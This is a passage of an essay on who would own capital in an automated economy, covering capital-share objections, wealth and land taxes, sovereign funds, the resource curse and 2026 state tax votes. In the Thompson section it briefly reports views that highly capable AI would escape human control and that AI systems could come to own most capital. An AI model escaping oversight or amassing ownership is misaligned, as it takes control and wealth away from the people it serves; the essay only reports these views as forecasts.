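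Robot factories could be built almost anywhere, including in poor countries, but their profits would go to whoever owned them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes a case in which a foreign company owns the AI that a country uses. The company charges licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output and uses the money to buy local companies. If the government does not tax the fees, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the country's capital. This version of the model assumes that foreigners cannot spend the fees on the country's goods. If they could, they would end up owning less. Their share would approach 100% if the fees rose as a share of output as automation spread, instead of staying fixed.

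Natural resources would help some countries, as they have helped the Gulf states attract data centres. But outsiders own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's, according to figures from Piketty that Trammell and Patel cite.

### Albrecht's objection

Albrecht thinks it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share could stop rising at 70% or 80%, once the return on capital is too low to cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting. Rapid progress makes this more likely because existing machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, capital must earn at least 33% a year for accumulation to continue.

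This objection matters even more for whether the elite is permanent than for how large the capital share becomes. In the Pasinetti example, a 25% wage share was enough for workers to own a third of the capital. A plateau like the one Albrecht describes would therefore still give people an important way to acquire capital, as long as wages were widely shared. Wealthy families could also be ruined if the technology they owned became obsolete.

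But the 33% requirement may be less demanding than it sounds. An automated factory that each year produced goods worth half its cost would exceed it, and the progress that made old machines obsolete would also make new ones more productive. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, but they expect automated production to grow anyway because machines would build more machines without waiting for workers. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell conceded that new kinds of goods might slow this growth, but thought they were unlikely to do so forever. Existing economies provide no test of whether machines would reproduce fast enough, because people still do part of the work.

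### Ben Thompson's objections

In *AI and the Human Condition*, a January 2026 article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson reasons that if robots could do everything, everyone could have everything they wanted, and asks why it would then matter who owned the robots. He suspects that the real concern is envy, because people judge what they have against what others have.

A permanent elite might not mean misery for everyone else. Trammell and Patel say their investment advice is for people who care about their relative economic position, and that absolute wages might be very high. But someone with no wages, capital or transfers couldn't buy even very cheap goods, and energy and land would still cost something. An owner of nearly everything might also gain political power, which does not become more plentiful as the number of robots grows.

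Thompson also expects people to keep finding work. He points out that nobody could have foreseen the jobs that replaced farm work. He thinks people will continue to want other people as artists, podcasters and romantic partners, and that AI-made art will make human art more valuable. If he is right, newcomers could still earn money and invest it. The number who could do so would depend on whether this demand supported many ordinary workers or a few stars.

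Thompson's most serious challenge to the forecast of a fixed elite is that AI could not plausibly become so capable while people still controlled it and today's property laws still applied. He thinks such AI would more likely escape human control. If it did not, he would expect ideas about ownership to change considerably as goods became abundant.

A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay similarly predicts that AI systems will end up owning most capital. New kinds of assets would appear faster than human investors could understand them, and AI systems would know more about their value. The human share of wealth would then fall towards zero, and today's rich would lose their position along with everyone else. Growiec and colleagues also mention that AI itself might control the gains from growth. They note that this would have the same effect on inequality among a country's people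 as the gains going to foreigners.

Trammell and Patel assume, without trying to show it, that human property rights would survive, and they work out who would then own what.

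## Taxes, transfers and political power

Who shares in an economy's gains depends on taxes and benefits as well as on income before tax. In rich countries, taxes and benefits already cut measured inequality by between a fifth and a half. A high enough tax on capital could in principle stop rich families from getting ever richer relative to everyone else, even if wages disappeared. It is much less certain that people whose work nobody needed could get such a tax passed and keep it in place.

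### How much governments redistribute now

Countries with similar inequality before taxes can end up far apart after them. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulates Gini coefficients from the Luxembourg Income Study, which puts national household surveys on a common basis:

| Country and year | Before taxes and benefits | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2021 | 0.486 | 0.255 | 48% |
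| Germany, 2020 | 0.506 | 0.302 | 40% |
| Denmark, 2022 | 0.477 | 0.288 | 40% |
| Japan, 2020 | 0.423 | 0.305 | 28% |
| United States, 2023 | 0.507 | 0.392 | 23% |
| Switzerland, 2019 | 0.401 | 0.310 | 23% |

In 2021, taxes and transfers reduced the average Gini coefficient across OECD countries from 0.46 to 0.32 and the share of people in relative poverty from 27% to 11%, according to the OECD's *Poverty and inequality*.

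Part of the difference between countries comes from how they organise pensions. Our World in Data's *Income inequality before and after taxes* (2023) points out that these figures count public pensions as redistribution but private ones as ordinary income. A retired Belgian on a state pension therefore appears to have almost no income before taxes and transfers, unlike an American with a company pension. The figures also leave out sales taxes, which take a larger share of poor people's income, and services such as schools and health care, which often help the poor most.

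In the United States, redistribution has grown without stopping the rise in inequality. The top 1% of households received 18% of income before means-tested transfers and federal taxes in 2022 and 14% after them, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). In 1979 the figures were 9% and 7%. Much of the extra help for the poorest fifth came as health insurance, whose value rose from 9% of their other income to 48%. Health insurance is valuable to people who need treatment, but they cannot save or invest it.

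These systems also depend heavily on wages. Personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of all tax revenue in the OECD, and most of that comes from people's pay. If wages vanished, governments would have to collect the money from capital, land or spending instead.

### Living on a common asset

Alaska and Norway turned oil revenue into investment funds that benefit people whether or not they work. Alaska pays part of the money directly to residents. In 2026, nearly 600,000 of them were due $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

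Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, but it makes a clear difference to the poor. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that since 1990 the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20–40%. Without it, up to 15% of children would live in poor families instead of 10%. It barely reduces overall inequality, lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.02, because the rich receive the same payment. *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (Berman, 2018) found no evidence of the social and economic harms that people often expect from such payments. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had not reduced employment, although more people worked part-time.

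Alaska could afford to pay larger dividends from its Permanent Fund. The fund was worth $91.9 billion in its latest annual report, or more than $150,000 per recipient, and it sent $3.8 billion to the state, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The 2026 dividends total about $720 million. The legislature sets the dividend each year and spends much of the fund's money on public services. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that cutting dividends to pay for government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. This is correct as a share of income, since losing $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. But poorer families may also rely more on the services.

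Norway's fund is far larger. It holds almost 23 trillion kroner, or about 4 million (roughly $420,000) per inhabitant, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*. The government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is less than 3% of the fund, or about $11,000 per person. The money goes into the general budget rather than to Norwegians as a dividend. The budget pays for pensions, health care and disability benefits of about two-thirds of a person's former earnings, up to a ceiling.

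A common asset can therefore support people without wages, though how much depends on its size and on how politicians use the income. Neither place has tried this with a population in which hardly anyone works. In Norway, most working-age adults have jobs, and taxes on the rest of the economy still fund most government spending.

### How high a wealth tax would have to be

Suppose a government taxes all wealth at a flat yearly rate, t, and pays the money back in equal amounts to everyone. Before the tax, one rich family's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the average. Let x be the wealth of each family member as a multiple of average wealth. The tax takes t × x each year and the payment returns t, so:

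yearly change in x = (2% − t) × x + t

If t is above 2%, x settles at t / (t − 2%), so a 3% tax holds the family at 3 / (3 − 2), or three times the average. If t is below 2%, x grows without limit and at an increasing pace. At exactly 2%, the family still gains on the average, but only by 2% of average wealth each year.

| Tax rate | Where the family's wealth settles | Wealth after 50 years, starting at 1,000 times the average |
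|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | About 2,700 times |
| 1% | Nowhere | About 1,650 times |
| 2% | Nowhere | About 1,001 times |
| 3% | 3 times the average | About 610 times |
| 5% | 1.7 times | About 220 times |
| 10% | 1.25 times | About 20 times |

A 3% tax would stop the richest families' wealth from growing faster than the average, but it would take about 500 years to reduce a family's wealth from 1,000 times the average to ten times.

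The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- the family is too small to affect the average;
- its 2-point advantage stays the same whatever the tax;
- nobody hides wealth or moves it abroad;
- people save everything they receive, so the tax does not slow the growth of average wealth.

The last assumption matters most. If people saved half of their payments, average wealth would grow more slowly, and the tax would have to exceed 4% to stop the family's wealth from growing faster than the average. If they spent all of their payments, no tax rate would be high enough, because the tax would slow the growth of everyone's wealth equally.

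Spending the money would still make a large difference to people's lives. If average wealth were $500,000 per person, a 3% wealth tax would pay everyone $15,000 a year, and the payment would grow as average wealth grew. The rich family would keep getting relatively richer, and people who spent the whole payment would own nothing, but those people would share in the economy's gains for as long as the payments continued.

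The 2-point advantage may also be too small for an automated economy. In the earlier example of unequal saving, the thriftier family pulled ahead by 8 points a year. A tax would have to exceed 8% to keep that family from pulling ahead indefinitely, and a 12% tax would hold its wealth at three times the average.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Effect on growth | Risk of capital flight | Effect on ownership |
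|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on capital | Lowers it by discouraging saving | High | Spreads it if people save what they receive |
| Inheritance tax | Probably lowers it less | Moderate, since rich people can move before they die | Breaks up fortunes once a generation |
| Flat consumption tax | Little, if paid back equally | Low | Lets it concentrate |
| Land tax | Little | Almost none | Lowers the price of land but leaves machines and companies alone |
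| Public stakes in AI firms | Depends on the price paid and the management | Low at a fair price, high if owners fear seizure | Moves it to the state |
| Grants of capital at birth | Depends on the tax that pays for them | Depends on the same tax | Gives everyone some, unless they sell it |

All six can raise the incomes of people without wages, but they do very different things to ownership.

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that, under full automation, a capital tax that reduces saving would lower the growth rate. They would accept slower growth because they think only redistributing capital can keep both income and power widely spread.

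Taxpayers have reacted strongly to existing wealth taxes. Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber, Matthias Krapf and colleagues (2022) found in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, the wealth people reported there rose by at least 43% over six years. About a quarter of this increase came from taxpayers moving in. Much of the rest probably reflects what people chose to declare, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a tax reduces investment in machines or buildings. Still, the number of OECD countries with a general wealth tax fell from 12 in 1990 to four in 2017.

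**Inheritance taxes.** Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. Inheritance taxes supply only 0.5% of tax revenue on average in the countries that have them, according to the OECD's *Inheritance Taxation in OECD Countries* (2021). An inheritance tax would work very slowly if people lived much longer.

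**Consumption taxes.** In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell explains that a flat consumption tax paid back equally does not discourage saving, because it takes the same proportion whenever people spend. But it does not stop those who save most from eventually owning nearly all the capital. If the tax rose with spending, rich people could postpone spending until a friendlier government lowered it. The flat tax is probably the best of the six for a society that cares only about everyone's standard of living, but it is a poor choice for one that worries about the power that comes with ownership.

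**Land taxes.** Landlords cannot avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad or producing less of it. But the tax cannot raise more than the land's rent, because a higher tax would make the land worthless to its owner. Natural resources other than urban land now earn about 5% of income. Taxing that could pay for a modest dividend but could not contain inequality between the owners of machines and everyone else. The potential revenue would rise if land became scarce.

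**Public stakes.** A government that owns a fifth of an AI company receives a fifth of its dividends without having to tax them. If it buys the shares at the market price, it needs the money to do so. If it demands them for nothing, the effect on investors is the same as a tax. Governments have recently shown some willingness to take such stakes. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, most of which it had already promised. Trammell and Patel also mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, which governments would regulate like utilities. Ordinary savers could buy shares in these companies, but people who could not afford shares would not be given any.

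If public ownership were taken to its limit, the state would own all the capital. Trammell and Patel note that AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another in such an economy. Citizens, however, would depend completely on whoever controlled the state.

**Grants at birth.** Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before age 18. By then it would grow to about $2,400 at a 5% return, or about $26,600 at 20%. The family in the earlier example needed $100,000 to live without wages, so even at 20% the grant would have to be several times larger.

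Grants can also be easy to abolish. Britain gave every child born from September 2002 at least £250 in a Child Trust Fund, but a new government ended the scheme for children born after the start of 2011. Those who had received the money kept it, which is an advantage of owning capital over receiving a yearly payment. But heirs can spend a grant and leave their own children with nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limiting how fast people may spend their capital, and also requiring the very rich to spend a minimum amount.

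### Whether capital taxes fall on workers

Albrecht argues that taxing capital would hurt the people it is meant to help, as long as they still earn wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment, so they earn less.

Suppose savers demand a return of 4% a year after tax and equipment loses 6% of its value each year, so capital has to earn 10%. A 25% tax on the return after depreciation raises the required return to 11.3%. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour, and the same production formula as before, the capital stock eventually falls by about 18% and wages by 6.5%. For every $100 the economy produced before the tax, workers lose $4.24 in wages, while the tax raises only $3.85. Workers would be slightly worse off even if the government gave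 them all the revenue.

Albrecht adds that taxing capital shrinks it even more when machines can easily replace workers. Capital taxes therefore work worst under the conditions that the forecast of a permanent elite depends on.

Studies of company taxes find that workers bear a large part of the cost, but not all. In *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch (2018) estimated that German workers paid about half of increases in local business taxes through lower wages. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar (2016), in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, put workers' share in American states at 30–35% and company owners' at about 40%. Capital is therefore less responsive to taxes than in Albrecht's basic model, at least over the years these studies cover.

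Albrecht's objection also weakens as fewer people depend on wages. If capital always earned more than savers demand, as unlimited growth requires, a tax could reduce owners' returns without pushing them below that level. The tax would slow growth but would not have to lower wages. People without jobs would gain from an equal payment even if the tax did lower wages, because they have no wage to lose. The objection is therefore strongest in the decades when most people still work, and it is a good reason to prefer land or consumption taxes during that time.

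### Whether countries could tax capital together

If one country taxes capital on its own, owners may move their capital elsewhere. They can do this gradually, by letting a factory wear out and building the next one abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new money into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year. Some robot factories might even operate in international waters or in space.

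Their remedy is for countries to tax capital together. This has worked on a smaller scale. A 2010 US law threatened a 30% tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Albrecht replies that a worldwide tax would stop capital from moving but could not stop people from saving less, so some of the machines would never be built. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would be inefficient, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the cost workers would bear.

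A more serious problem is that countries might not cooperate. Tax havens are small today because they have few workers. In an automated economy, the country with the lowest taxes might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest of the world combined, and other countries could no longer threaten it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments monitor and enforce agreements, but they call this hope tenuous.

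Recent experience supports their caution. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, after pressure from the United States.

### Why elites shared power

All these policies need a government willing to adopt them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers an influential explanation of how ordinary people first gained control of governments. In its model, the poor can occasionally threaten a revolution, for example when a crisis makes it easier to organise. The rich could promise to share their income, but the poor know the rich will break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set taxes themselves even when there is no threat of revolution.

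Britain's history fits this account fairly well. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines and burned barns. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that areas near these riots were more likely to elect supporters of electoral reform in 1831, and Parliament widened the franchise in 1832. The rioters had power because they could do damage, even though machines were making their work less valuable.

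Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico give less weight to fear in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that many of the British elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to compete by offering clean water and other public services instead of favours. Extending the vote did not by itself lead to heavy taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that top tax rates rose mainly when governments conscripted mass armies. Voters then thought it fair that the rich should contribute money if others risked their lives. This argument for taxing the rich would be weaker if robots replaced conscripts.

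### The "intelligence curse"

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, applied this history to automation in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Democracy has been rare for most of the history of states and became common only after industrialisation. If it spread because industrial economies gave workers bargaining power, it could become less common when they lose that power. Strikes would no longer stop production, and a government with automated police and soldiers would not risk their refusing to fire on a crowd.

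Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments and companies now benefit from healthy, educated people, who produce more and pay more tax. They argue that once AI produces nearly everything, powerful institutions will have less reason to invest in people or listen to them. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments and poorer citizens because their rulers can rely on income from the resource. They propose building AI that keeps people economically useful, spreading it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before this happens.

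### How good the evidence for the resource curse is

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the timing of oil discoveries to estimate that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq had, left a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than its earlier trend implied.

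Evidence from Colombian towns supports the idea that taxpayers get better treatment. In *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance*, Luis Martínez (2023) found that towns improved schooling, health and water supplies more when they collected extra local taxes than when they received the same amount in oil royalties.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) reached the opposite conclusion about democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They compared each country with its own past, going back as far as 1800, and found that oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic. Many oil states were dictatorships before anyone found oil there. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep most of the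 profits. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the profits.

The claim that natural resources slow economic growth is also disputed. Countries that depended on resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades, but Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008) point out in *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* that a country may depend on such exports because the rest of its economy is failing. When they measured resources in the ground instead of dependence on exports, countries with more resources grew faster. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) found in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* that resources slowed growth only where institutions were weak.

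On balance, oil seems to help existing rulers stay in power, whether they are democratic or not. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This is moderately good news for countries that are already democracies when AI arrives. But Norway's government has always needed its people as workers, soldiers and officials, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of them. Oil is also easier to tax than AI, because no company can move an oil field to another country.

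### Whether votes outlast bargaining power

People can keep political rights after losing the economic power they used to win them. Retired people cannot strike, yet no democracy has stopped paying their pensions, and politicians are usually afraid to try. This is evidence that votes work without economic leverage, but it is weakened by the fact that most workers expect to retire and many have retired parents. An owner of robots would have no similar reason to vote for payments to everyone else.

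Trammell and Patel think redistribution will become easier while democracy lasts. High taxes today discourage people from working hard or starting companies. If machines did all the work, high taxes would discourage only saving. They also expect voters to regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. However, neither change would make the rich less willing to oppose redistribution.

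In reply to Garfinkel's argument, Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may make it easier for many people to do great harm, for example with biological weapons, and a society might find a safer way to keep that kind of power widely spread, though they don't say how. A reader commenting on the essay objects that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that the state would have good reason to control a population able to use them. The reader adds that governments now depend on people to think, to enforce orders and not to revolt, and that all three forms of dependence could weaken along with the demand for labour.

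The objection to relying on weapons is convincing. People have a better chance if they use their votes now, while their work is still valuable, to acquire assets or legal rights that are hard to take away.

Rich people already have considerable political influence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect on the outcome after accounting for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. But average and affluent citizens usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that when the rich and the middle class disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time.

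### The 2026 votes on taxing the rich

California held the most direct test of the question in November 2026, when it voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth that would mostly have funded health care. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Billionaires spent $378 million against it, and voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that voters also passed Proposition 42, a rival measure that billionaires had put on the ballot. It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it.

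Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The Democratic governor and the state's main teachers' union also opposed the tax, and critics warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. The margin was under six points, so the spending may have decided the result, but nobody can show that it did.

Taxes on high incomes did much better in the same election. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), Californians indefinitely extended a higher rate on incomes above $371,000. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted a graduated income tax that charges 8.4% on income above $1 million. Lawmakers in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes on people with incomes above $1 million. Far less money went into the Washington and Colorado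 campaigns than into California's.

These results show that voters can still raise taxes on the rich, although an income tax does little to reduce the fortune of someone who rarely sells shares. They also show that fighting a tax can cost far less than paying it. The $378 million was less than 0.4% of what the union expected the wealth tax to collect, so billionaires could have spent many times as much and still saved money. The union plans to try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund health care.
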